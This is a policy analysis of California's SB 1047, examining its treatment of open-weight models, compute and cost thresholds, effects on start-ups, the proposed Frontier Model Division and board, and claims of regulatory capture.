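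Lawyers' summaries do not resolve the question. Foley & Lardner and Orrick wrote theirs in July, before the cost floor existed. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned document that was friendly to the August text, defined a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model. It used the $10 million figure to explain when a fine-tuned model became a new covered model and to say that people who spent less on fine-tuning had no duties of their own. It did not use the figure to limit what counted as a derivative. The summary either missed the gap or read the wording as not creating one. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court had to decide the question.

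### A "de facto ban" or a "purgatory"

Y Combinator had claimed that the kill switch and the safety evaluations "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". The final text excluded downloaded copies from the shutdown requirement, so only the evaluations and the rule against releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk could support the claim.

Developers could still have released many open models under these rules. A company that tried to make its own model dangerous by fine-tuning it, and failed, could have published the weights and relied on its test records.

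The position changes if the fine-tuned model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. A company that kept this model closed could screen requests, check customers' identities and withdraw access at the first sign of misuse, and it might persuade a court that the remaining risk was reasonable. An open developer could take none of these precautions after release, so it would probably have had to withhold the weights or train a new model without the dangerous material. The bill would in effect have prohibited the most dangerous open models while allowing closed models with similar abilities.

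Supporters saw one reason for the bill in the fact that a dangerous model is harder to contain when anyone can download it. This difficulty is also the main weakness in Howard's proposal to regulate only deployment. That approach works for companies that offer a product to the public, but a terrorist group running a model in private would not report its deployment.

Dean Ball said in February that the bill would effectively outlaw new open-source models, but he also used a milder word, "purgatory", for the position it would leave them in. "Purgatory" describes the final text better than "ban" does. An open developer could lawfully have released a covered model, but it could not have been sure that a court would later consider its tests good enough. It also could not have corrected a mistake after release, whereas a closed developer could have added a safeguard the next day.

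That uncertainty alone might have changed what companies did. Bloomberg Law reported that opponents feared Meta would close its models, leaving start-ups with nothing to build on if they could not afford to train their own. House Science Committee Democrats likewise told the Assembly speaker that the bill would encourage developers to keep highly capable systems closed. The August amendments softened the liability for downstream use but did not remove it. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* conceded that the amendments had "genuinely improved" the bill, but quoted Lofgren's complaint that it still applied liability to downstream use.

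Wiener replied that the bill had special protections for open source. It created an advisory committee on open-source AI and reserved a seat for the open-source community on the board overseeing the Frontier Model Division. These provisions gave open developers some say, but a16z was right that they did not reduce anyone's duties. Under the introduced text, the committee would have advised on tax credits only for open models that were not covered models, so a company could not have received those credits for releasing a covered open model.

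### Open-weight models in late 2026

Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models, which are some months behind the best closed ones. SB 1047 cannot have caused American companies to lose the lead in open models, because it never became law. The critics' prediction could still be right, since the bill might have made American companies fall further behind. But the Chinese lead makes the bill's likely benefit smaller. According to Wiener, SB 1047 would have applied to a Chinese developer that did business in California. The state would have had trouble enforcing an order in China, however, and no order could have recalled weights already downloaded.

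The short lag between closed and open models also matters for the supporters' case. If open models stay only a few months behind, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model will soon be available in a form that nobody can switch off. Safeguards on the closed model would then provide protection for only a limited time.

The bill counted the compute and money spent on training, so a high benchmark score does not establish that a model would have been covered. When the legislature debated the bill, no publicly released model had used more than 10^26 operations in training. Meta's largest open model, Llama 3.1 405B, had used more than 3 × 10^25, according to figures that a16z cited.

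Chinese developers have since built strong models with much less compute. One of them, Moonshot, reported that its 2025 model, Kimi K2, used 32 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 per cent of the bill's threshold.

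## The size thresholds and the claim that start-ups would be caught

Kimi K2 fell far below the size threshold in the final version of SB 1047, but the February 2024 version might have covered it. That version applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to any model that could be expected to perform about as well as those models on common benchmarks, regardless of its training cost.

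Within days, Dean Ball pointed out in Hyperdimensional that supporters had presented the high threshold as a way to spare small companies, but the performance clause brought those companies back under the bill. Open-source developers competed on efficiency, and almost every week one of them matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, with a small fraction of its parameters. Another clause covered models of "similar general capability" without specifying what they had to be similar to.

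Ball was right about the text, though its effect would have taken time. Nobody had yet trained a model with 10^26 operations, so no start-up could have matched one. But the text set the benchmark at the performance of 2024 models, which later improvements in training methods would have made cheaper to match.

In the spring, the bill still contained a reworded clause covering models trained with enough computing power that they could be expected to match the benchmark scores of the largest models. Rinehart (2024), in *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California*, warned of "a cascading downward effect" and expected the clause to cover Microsoft's small language models. Microsoft could have argued that those models did well for reasons other than computing power, but it could not have been sure of winning.

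By June, legislators had replaced the performance clause with a price.

| Text (2024) | A new model was covered if | A fine-tuned covered model became a new covered model if |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Training took more than 10^26 operations, or the model performed similarly | No separate size test |
| 20 June | Training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million | Fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations |
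| Enrolled | The same | Fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million |

Wiener told Y Combinator and a16z in July that he had made the cost amendment to avoid covering start-ups. The amendment also answered Y Combinator's complaint that courts could apply the bill to "pedestrian software" such as Google's search algorithm. The bill's definition of artificial intelligence was broad enough to include much ordinary software, as a16z also complained, but ordinary software does not take $100 million of computing to train.

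### What 10^26 operations cost

The California Legislature's enrolled text required a developer to make its own reasonable estimate of what its training run cost, using the average market rate for cloud computing when training began. This applied even to a company that owned its chips.

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The time needed for 10^26 operations is:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

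At $2 an hour, the run costs about $139 million, so the bill covers the model. Below about $1.44 an hour, the run costs less than $100 million and the bill does not cover the model, although it is just as capable.

The example assumes that training achieves about 40 per cent of a chip's peak speed, which is slightly high for the chips that Chinese companies used in 2024 and 2025. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated training costs for two of those companies using 15 to 35 per cent of a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Some developers also train with less precise numbers, which raises the peak speed to about 1.5 × 10^15 in the paper's calculation.

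| Useful speed of one chip | Cost of 10^26 operations at $1.50 an hour | At $2 | At $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of normal peak | $281 million | $374 million | $562 million |
| 35% of normal peak | $120 million | $160 million | $241 million |
| 4 × 10^14, as in the example | $104 million | $139 million | $208 million |
| 35% of peak with less precise numbers | $79 million | $105 million | $157 million |

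At these prices, a model trained with just over 10^26 operations would usually have met the cost test as well, though an efficient developer paying a low price could have stayed below the cost threshold.

### Whether cheaper computing would have caught small firms

In its August letter, a16z called it "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover a large number of start-ups, because computing power keeps getting cheaper. It compared the bill with export controls from the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" slower than a modern smartphone. In September, after the bill had passed, the law professor Jess Miers published *SB 1047: California's Recipe For AI Stagnation* on the technology blog Techdirt. Miers also expected better chips to bring smaller developers over the threshold, within five to ten years.

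Both predictions are wrong for newly trained models because of the cost test. If the price in the example fell to $1 an hour, 10^26 operations would cost $69 million, and a developer would have to perform more than 1.44 × 10^26 before the bill applied. Cheaper computing would therefore have let companies train larger models without being covered. The $100 million threshold would also have risen with inflation from 2026. A firm would have been covered only if it spent more than the threshold on computing for one model, and few people would describe a firm with that much to spend as small.

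The export controls limited chip speed regardless of price, so the comparison fits only a rule that counts operations and ignores cost. The fine-tuning rule in the July text, which a16z was criticizing, was such a rule because it did not yet have a cost floor. At $2 an hour, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, but a tenfold fall in price would have cut that to about $4 million, which many start-ups could have afforded. The August amendment excluded fine-tuning at that price by adding the $10 million floor. A well-funded start-up could still have spent $10 million on fine-tuning, but it would also have needed access to a covered model and a reason to retrain it on that scale.

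Legislators never added a minimum cost to the definition of a large computing cluster. At normal precision, a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of the chips in Denain and Wu's calculation to reach the threshold of 10^20 operations a second, so faster chips would have brought smaller cloud companies under the definition. These companies would still have had no duties until a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model.

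### What start-ups spend on training

The a16z letter also claimed that training costs at early-stage start-ups already "routinely exceed" $100 million. As evidence, it cited an article about investment in AI companies and said that several firms in a16z's portfolio had raised well over that amount.

The money a start-up raises is a poor measure of what one training run costs, because the start-up also has to pay its staff, buy data, serve its customers and run many experiments before it trains a model for release. The letter included data in the cost of training, but the bill counted only computing power.

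Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on final training runs with their total spending on computing for research and development. Final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of the total at OpenAI, and for 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. Z.ai spent $216 million on this computing in a year and MiniMax spent $141 million, so their final runs cost about $27 million and $32 million respectively. Those sums covered all the models each company released in roughly a year. At $2 per GPU-hour, MiniMax's entire research computing budget would have bought about one run of 10^26 operations.

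The bill did not specify whether failed experiments, or computing used to generate training data, counted towards the cost of a model. Even if a court had counted some of these expenses, few early-stage companies would have come close to spending $100 million on one model, and to be covered they would also have had to use more than 10^26 operations to train it.

Wiener's answer that the bill covered "only large labs, not startups" was nearly right, but it depended on what counts as a start-up. SB 1047's thresholds applied to the model, regardless of the company's age, revenue or headcount. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, released a model large enough to be covered less than two years later. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) wrote that the bill did not create exorbitant costs "for startups seeking to train large models", but any start-up that trained one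 would have had the same duties as Google.

Later legislation also sets thresholds by company size. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists both compute cost and revenue among the tests in American frontier AI bills.

### Start-ups that modify someone else's model

The a16z letter also wrongly claimed that anyone who modified a covered model would be subject to the law, since small changes would not have made a company a developer. For example, a start-up that connected a covered model to its customer database would have had none of a developer's duties.

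Miers made the same mistake about the enrolled text, writing that companies would have to conduct a safety assessment every time they updated a derivative. Miers also gave BERT, which Google released in 2018, as an example of a covered model. BERT is much smaller than GPT-3, which Miers put at about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold. The article still described the "positive safety determination", which was no longer in the bill.

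Even the original developer would have had less paperwork for derivatives than Miers suggested. If it had filed a statement of compliance for a covered model, it would have been exempt from the requirement to file another within 30 days of releasing each derivative.

### The prediction that the number of covered models would triple

In August 2024, a16z wrote that at least three models already exceeded the bill's threshold and that the number would probably triple or more within a year. It named Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, as a likely third, GPT-4.

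These models had passed 3 × 10^25 operations, a16z believed, but that was the threshold for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The companies had trained all three from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10^26. None of them reached it, so the correct count was zero. GPT-4 may not have passed the lower threshold either. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power in AI and was a16z's source for the growth figures, estimates that it took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train.

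The prediction of growth was more reasonable than the count. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. It projected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 (about 10 in its low scenario and 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The study counts training runs, not each later variant, which is roughly how SB 1047 would have treated small fine-tunes.

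### Which models the bill would have covered by late 2026

Companies keep most training figures secret, so any count for late 2026 is an estimate. The evidence points to the low end of Epoch's range.

Epoch's mid-2025 list contains 33 models above 10^25 operations, but gives only two estimates above 10^26. Grok-3 is at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch labels the Claude estimate speculative because the true figure could be as low as 5 × 10^25. Epoch gives no number for several other models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More than a year later, the largest known run was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, according to Epoch AI. The projection of 30 models was based on the largest run growing more than fourfold each year.

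Grok 4 would have easily met the cost test. At the speed in the example, its training took about 350 million chip-hours, so the bill would have covered it unless the price of computing fell below 29 cents per chip-hour.

Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations. These included some that advanced the frontier, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, a commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) guessed that the company's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more, which is consistent with Anthropic's careful wording.

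A reasonable estimate is therefore about ten covered models, though the true number could be much higher or lower. xAI, which Epoch AI now calls SpaceXAI, would almost certainly have had some of them. The other most likely developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, since Epoch lists these four and xAI as the leading developers in its data on computing power. According to Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2025. If OpenAI had used all of it to train one model at the speed in the example, it would have reached 10^26 operations in less than two days.

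Three of these companies began as start-ups, and all five can afford lawyers. Epoch's figures contain no evidence that SB 1047 would by now have covered the "large number of startups" that a16z predicted.

### Compliance costs

Critics expected the bill's paperwork to be expensive. Rinehart called it "an extensive safety compliance regime" and listed the steps a developer would have to complete before training and again before release. a16z objected that the lack of standard measures of AI safety would make audits harder for both auditors and the companies they examined. It also argued that start-ups, unlike large firms, would struggle to pay for lawyers, and cited an article about OpenAI's losses as support.

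The complaint about audits was sound, because the enrolled text required the first audits in 2026 but gave the state until 1 January 2027 to issue the rules for them. Auditors would have had to rely on "best practices" for a kind of audit that hardly anyone had performed. Developers would also have had to keep their safety protocols, test records and audit reports while a model was in use and for five years afterwards.

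The burden of compliance would have depended on the company's size. If final runs take about the share of research computing that Denain and Wu found, a developer with a $100 million run spends between $440 million and $1 billion a year on research computing. If auditors, lawyers and extra testing cost this company $5 million a year, they would add about 1 per cent or less to that spending. The same $5 million could ruin a company with ten employees, which is why the thresholds mattered so much to the argument.

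In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) used recent California privacy rules and federal regulations under President Biden's order on AI as benchmarks, and concluded that compliance could cost billions of dollars across the economy. California's privacy rules apply to many kinds of businesses, so they are a weak guide to a bill that would have regulated a handful of developers.

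The bill might have affected start-ups indirectly, since a developer could have passed its costs on in the price of access to its models, or released fewer of them. Miers, like Ramakrishnan, worried that liability would discourage developers from looking for dangers, and thought that extra state scrutiny would make this worse. The enrolled text worked against this by making how rigorously a developer investigated relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care.

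Miers also expected companies to shrink their models to stay below the threshold. A company planning to spend $105 million might have trimmed its training run or looked hard for a lower market price, but the incentive would have been weak for one planning to spend $700 million, which is what Grok 4's training would have cost at $2 an hour.

a16z also claimed that competitors or criminals could obtain confidential information from the reports "through a simple California Public Records Act request". The enrolled text exempted the safety protocol and the audit report from that law, and let developers remove trade secrets and dangerous details from the copies they published. It did not exempt the annual statement of compliance or reports of safety incidents, both of which could have included sensitive material. General exceptions in the records law might have protected them, but a cautious company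 would have wanted an explicit exemption in the bill.

### Computing power as a measure of danger

Y Combinator objected that a count of operations might not capture what future models could do. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener said he understood the concern but defended the threshold of 10^26 operations as a clear way to exclude models that tests had already shown could not cause critical harm. He did not argue that every model above that threshold would be dangerous.

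Training compute is known before training and is hard for a company to dispute afterwards. It also tracks performance well enough that Epoch can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch found that these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size matters near a legal threshold, and the relationship between compute and performance changes as developers learn to get better results from less compute.

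DeepSeek, a Chinese company, showed how quickly it can change. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding. R1 was built on an earlier model, V3, which DeepSeek reported took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That number of chip-hours is about 4 per cent of the total in the worked example. DeepSeek's figures exclude experiments before the final run, so they understate what V3 cost to develop, but SB 1047's thresholds also concerned training.

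Reasoning models weaken the measure in another way. After a model's main training, developers train it further to solve problems step by step. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that for a time this gave gains comparable to those from a much larger main training run at a tiny fraction of the cost. These models also use more computing power each time they answer, which the bill did not count.

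OpenAI's releases illustrate the change. Rinehart had expected GPT-5 to pass the bill's threshold. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used less computing power in GPT-5's main training than it had for GPT-4.5, which Epoch puts at only 6.4 × 10^25 operations. Many observers had found GPT-4.5 disappointing despite its size. Grok 4, with the largest known training run, was not clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

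Epoch data analyst Josh You attributed part of the pause in scaling to a chip shortage, so the old relationship may partly return as companies finish new data centres. But Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 suggests efficiency has continued to matter. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms and that AI's growing role in research could speed this up. According to IT之家, he added that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation.

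This strongly supports the critics' technical argument, because it comes from a company that would benefit from a high threshold. It also conflicts with their warning about start-ups. They warned that the bill would cover too many harmless models, but the experience of 2025 and 2026 suggests that it would have missed too many capable ones. Newsom made a similar complaint about small models when he vetoed the bill.

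Governments still base their thresholds on operation counts. California and New York use 10^26 operations in their current laws, and the European Union uses 10^25 (Rijo 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulators lower the figure for large developers to 10^25 and also consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

Under SB 1047, that change would have had little effect. From 2027, the state agency could have lowered the number of operations, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million floor. At the speed and price in the example, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million. The amendment that protected start-ups would therefore also have exempted efficient models, however dangerous they became. The performance clause that Ball attacked in February 2024 could have covered those models, but only by regulating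 the small companies that might build them.

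## The proposed state regulator

The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have let a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, revise the bill's compute threshold, because any fixed threshold would eventually go out of date. Free-market critics had objected to the division since February. They expected it to charge high fees, know too little about AI and, over time, regulate much more than catastrophic risk.

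### From a division to a board

As introduced, the bill placed the division in California's Department of Technology. Developers would have sent it their certifications and incident reports. The division would have published summaries of the certifications, advised the Attorney General on possible violations, and run confidential forums where developers could compare safety practices without breaking antitrust law.

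The division's guidance would have been binding, because the bill required developers to follow all "covered guidance", which included the division's own. The division could also have added criteria for safety protocols and required extra information in the annual certifications.

In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection moved the division to the Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology. The committee gave the division power to revise the compute thresholds from 2027 and made an optional scheme for accrediting auditors compulsory from 2028. But its amendments also weakened the division's guidance, which developers now only had to "consider".

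The committee's staff recognised that this gave one office a lot of power. The division would decide both which companies the bill covered and how strictly to enforce compliance. The committee therefore put a five-member Board of Frontier Models in charge of the division, with seats for academia, industry and the open-source community. Legislators agreed with the critics that the division needed a check, but they thought a board could provide one.

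The 3 July text removed the division's power to accredit auditors and required it to issue guidance on audits instead. In August, legislators cut the division from the bill and assigned its rule-making to the Government Operations Agency, subject to approval by a board enlarged to nine members.

### Why critics expected the agency to grow

Much of the free-market case came from public choice, a branch of economics which assumes that officials and politicians respond to incentives just as business owners do. An official who finds nothing to regulate will struggle to justify a budget, and so has a reason to find something. Lobbying is also uneven. A teachers' union whose members might lose their jobs has more reason to organise and press legislators than parents who would each save a little on tutoring.

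Dean Ball applied this reasoning to AI in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*. He asked readers to imagine working at the Frontier Model Division in a future without AI catastrophes:

1. The employee has little to do except file paperwork, and wants to prove that the division is useful.
2. Parents start teaching their children at home with AI. Public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions complain to legislators.
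3. Legislators turn to the division because it has the state's experts on these models. The division cooperates, partly to protect its budget.
4. Someone looks again at the developer's safety certification and decides that it is inadequate. The state demands the company's records or sues.
5. Legislators reward the division with more staff and wider powers.

Ball used schools only as an example, and expected doctors and lawyers to defend their work in the same way. The scenario depends on his belief that large general-purpose models will outperform specialised ones. If he is right, the state will regulate the same model that teaches children, because that model might also help someone build a weapon.

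The economist Tyler Cowen, who had published Ball's critique on Marginal Revolution in April, similarly warned that once regulators exist, they look for things to regulate.

Ball acknowledged that the division could not approve or reject models. It could not sue anyone either, so the fourth step needed the Attorney General's help. But the Attorney General could have sued over a real flaw in the safety protocol, whatever the motive for looking for it, without showing that AI was harming schools. Until the August amendments narrowed the large penalties, the state could have sought one even if the flaw had hurt nobody.

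The definition of critical harm would have been another obstacle. If a governor had wanted to punish a company because its model produced a misleading political image, the Attorney General would have had to persuade a court that the company had broken duties concerned with mass casualties and comparable disasters. Official guidance, such as advice to restrict misinformation, would have been an easier way to put pressure on the company. The final bill authorised guidance only on critical harms, so such advice would have exceeded the agency's powers, but a company might have followed it to avoid a dispute with the state.

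No wording in the bill could have prevented Ball's fifth step, because a later legislature can always expand an agency's powers. One of his readers replied that legislators could do this without SB 1047 too. The reader argued that after an AI scandal, politicians with no existing regulator would pass a new law in a panic, and that it would probably be broader and worse. They disagreed about whether an existing agency makes expansion more likely, because politicians can easily use it, or less likely, because they can say a regulator is already in place. Ball explained how an agency could make expansion more likely, but he offered no comparison with other agencies to show how often this happens.

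Another reader pointed out on Hyperdimensional that technology companies have political influence too. This weakens the prediction that threatened professions would win, since AI developers also have much at stake and can afford lobbyists. But the regulator would be no more independent, because companies could press it to serve their interests instead.

### Fees, expertise and slow rules

In his February essay for Hyperdimensional, Ball suspected that the division's fees might become "a kind of implicit tax on AI activity". The R Street Institute later called them "effectively a tax on new AI models" and wrote that companies would pay them when seeking the board's approval. The bill had no such approval process. It provided for a fee when a developer submitted a certification, and capped the division's fees at the reasonable cost of running it. The division could spend the money only if the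 legislature appropriated it.

The cap was weaker than it looks, because a division that hired more people would have had higher costs to recover. Each developer's fee would also have depended on how many developers shared those costs. If the division had cost $10 million a year and split this equally among ten covered models, the fee would have been $1 million per model, or 1 per cent of the smallest training budget the bill covered. If only one model had been covered, its developer would have paid the full $10 million. The fees could therefore have been substantial in the early years, but the enrolled text did not include them.

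Critics also doubted that California could hire the right people. Ball warned in February that the division's experts would be expensive, and predicted in August that it would be "inexpertly staffed". The two complaints are consistent, since the state would have had to compete with AI companies for staff or manage with less qualified people.

R Street Institute's *Lawmakers think they are smart enough to control AI* made a similar point about legislators. It quoted Assembly member Jim Wood, who admitted before voting for the bill that he knew "very little as a matter of fact" about AI. His admission is a reason to doubt the bill, but also a reason for legislators to leave technical details to specialists.

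The enrolled bill reserved five of the nine board seats for experts: two academics working on AI and one specialist each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Ball thought the need for a weapons expert showed that the federal government should do the job. Staff at the Government Operations Agency would have written the rules for the board to approve, and the bill set no qualifications for those staff.

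R Street also worried about the "pacing problem", in which technology advances faster than regulators can adapt. It expected cheaper computing to bring small companies under the bill before the division could raise the threshold. The bill's cost floors removed that danger, although there was no floor for fine-tuned models until August.

### How much the agency could change

The privacy committee's staff gave two reasons for letting an expert body revise the thresholds. Better data and model designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous. Models trained with 10^26 might instead prove harmless, and the state would then waste time on them while much larger models needed attention. An agency could respond to either development without waiting for a new law.

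Critics thought the bill gave the agency too much freedom. R Street wrote that the division would have "sweeping authority" to define its own scope. Context Fund objected to a "politically-controlled agency with unilateral power to set standards" in its *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*. Ball wrote that the division could change the compute threshold for fine-tuned models "at will".

The bill required the thresholds to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards. The agency also had to consider how much computing power had gone into models already identified as dangerous, the thresholds in federal rules, and advice from academics, companies and open-source developers. The committee's staff described the agency's discretion as "considerably constrained".

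For newly trained models, the cost floor was a firmer limit than any of these criteria. If 10^26 operations cost $139 million, as in the earlier example, then $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25. At those prices, lowering the threshold below that figure would have covered no more models. If computing were more expensive, the agency could have covered more models by lowering the threshold further, but never one that cost less than $100 million to train. It could have raised the threshold as far as the evidence justified, so it had more power to narrow the bill's coverage of new models than to expand it.

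Ball's case was much stronger on fine-tuning, because the June and July texts set no minimum cost for it. At the same price, a threshold of 10^22 operations would have applied to a fine-tuning project costing about $14,000 if it started from a covered model. The required criteria might not have prevented the division from setting a threshold that low. The committee's own staff had cited evidence that a small amount of fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, and the division could have used such evidence to justify its choice.

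Ball also asked whether the division could set different thresholds for different industries, such as education or legal services, and saw no reason why not. However, the bill called for a single fine-tuning threshold and tied it to the risk of critical harm, which has little to do with the industry in which a model is used.

The August cost floor removed the danger to small fine-tuning projects, but another August change gave the agency more freedom. The July text directed the division to focus on models that posed "the greatest risk" of critical harm, while the enrolled text referred to models that posed "significant risk", a test many more models could meet. Orrick had advised businesses in July that annual revisions might extend the bill's reach.

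### Guidance that developers only had to consider

The agency would have had the most discretion over safety guidance, which could include "more specific components of, or requirements under" the developers' duties. In August, Ball's *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* objected to "unelected bureaucrats" setting "nebulous" guidelines. The enrolled text required the guidance to be consistent with federal guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in his guide that the state guidance was not mandatory.

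Ball answered that the guidelines would probably become "de facto rules" anyway. He was probably right. If the state sued a company for failing to take reasonable care, the company would have had to explain to a judge why it had ignored the state's written advice, and few lawyers would have recommended that risk.

However, guidance would also have addressed part of the critics' own complaint that developers could not know what reasonable care required, since a developer that had followed detailed official advice would have had a good defence. Ball did not think this benefit justified the guidance, because he expected it to produce "more unpredictable rule by bureaucratic fiat".

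### Whether the division survived "in all but name"

After the August amendments, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that the division "still exists in all but name" and that the Board of Frontier Models now handled most of the division's important functions. Calvin, writing for the bill's sponsors, said that legislators had removed the division and scaled down its duties because stakeholders worried about too much bureaucracy. But he described the three remaining responsibilities as the division's "most important".

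| Division's power in July | What the enrolled text did with it |
|---|---|
| Revise the compute thresholds | Gave it to the Government Operations Agency, with board approval |
| Issue safety guidance | Gave it to the agency, with board approval |
| Issue guidance on audits | Gave the agency power to make binding rules, with board approval |
| Receive certifications and incident reports | Sent statements of compliance and incident reports to the Attorney General |
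| Publish summaries of certifications and anonymised incident reports | Dropped |
| Advise the Attorney General on violations | Dropped |
| Charge fees | Dropped |
| Propose jury instructions | Dropped, with four factors for judging reasonable care in the bill itself |
| Advise on AI-related states of emergency | Dropped |
| Appoint an open-source advisory committee | Dropped, with an open-source seat kept on the board |

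Ball was right that the power to make rules had survived, and the state's power over audits had grown. But the bill no longer provided for the employee in his story, who reads companies' filings and looks for something wrong with them. Ball had told a reader that the Attorney General or another law enforcement body should handle narrow interventions. He objected to "people who do nothing but work on regulating advanced AI models all day". Legislators had moved some way towards his preferred arrangement by sending the filings to the Attorney General.

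The board was still a new body concerned only with AI, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) later called it "a new state agency". Context Fund had complained that the July board had no term limits, and the enrolled text limited members to eight consecutive years. The board would still have been open to political pressure. Although the text required members to be free of outside influence, it let the politicians who had appointed them dismiss them at any time, so a governor or legislative leader who disliked a member's vote could have replaced that member.

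California did not create such a board in SB 53. According to Brookings, developers report critical safety incidents to the state's existing Office of Emergency Services. Mintz (2025) notes that the law also requires annual recommendations on how to update it. Legislators decide whether to act on them, which limits officials' discretion but makes the law slower to adapt.

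## Charges of regulatory capture and conflicts of interest

Dean Ball expected an AI regulator to grow, and the same reasoning led people to ask who would gain from SB 1047. Some critics accused the largest AI companies of wanting the bill because it would shut out smaller rivals. Others accused a network of safety advocates of writing it to serve their own beliefs or businesses. The bill's supporters answered that the most vocal opponents were investors protecting their money, or people those investors had backed.

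### Whether large companies stood to gain

From the New World warned that SB 1047 would "permanently entrench large AI companies over startups", because only established firms could afford the paperwork. Suspicion of the big companies predated the bill. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that many people distrusted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, when he urged Congress to regulate AI in May 2023.

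The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can protect them from competition. A large company may welcome a rule that costs it $5 million a year if the rule also burdens rivals enough to drive away those that would have taken $50 million of its profits.

SB 1047's final thresholds would have imposed compliance costs on the biggest firms but not on most start-ups. Stigler's theory of regulatory capture therefore predicts that large companies would oppose the bill, and most of them did.

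The charge of regulatory capture was more plausible against the February text, whose performance clause could have imposed the same duties on a small company with an efficient model. It was also somewhat plausible for open-weight models under every version. If Meta had stopped releasing its most capable models, start-ups would have had to rely more on paid access to closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Google, but both of those companies opposed the bill.

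### The companies' positions

Trade groups opposed SB 1047 early. In a coalition letter of 26 March 2024, CalChamber (2024) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Microsoft and Meta also sent long letters. Rob Sherman, a Meta executive, objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", as the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported. Meta had an obvious interest in this objection because it gave its models away.

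The Markup noticed that the companies said little about the bill's whistleblower protections, even in these letters. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, thought the companies' real concern was liability.

OpenAI published its opposition on 21 August, after legislators had made most of the final amendments. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons of mass destruction are a matter of national security, and that states competing for scarce experts would weaken the federal agencies that deal with these weapons. It wanted states to work on narrower problems, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI did not object to any particular test, audit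 or deadline, but it did object to giving the Attorney General and a state board responsibility for these risks.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that regulation of this kind was premature and that companies should first agree on how to write safety policies. In July, Anthropic told legislators that it would support the bill if they amended it, and it viewed the bill more favourably after they did. Elon Musk supported the bill, which would probably have covered his company xAI.

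Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who favoured the bill, argued on his blog Astral Codex Ten that opposition from OpenAI, Meta and Google proved the capture theory exactly wrong. Their opposition is strong evidence that the three companies did not arrange the bill to hurt their rivals, because a company has little reason to lobby against a law it secretly wants, especially when the vote may be close.

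The large companies' opposition is weaker evidence about the bill's effects. A law can entrench large companies even if none of them asked for it, and From the New World's warning was mostly about effects. A company might also oppose a state law because it expects more influence over a federal one. OpenAI had endorsed a bill in Congress to put the US AI Safety Institute on a firmer legal footing. It may have wanted a friendlier regulator, or just one set of rules for the whole country.

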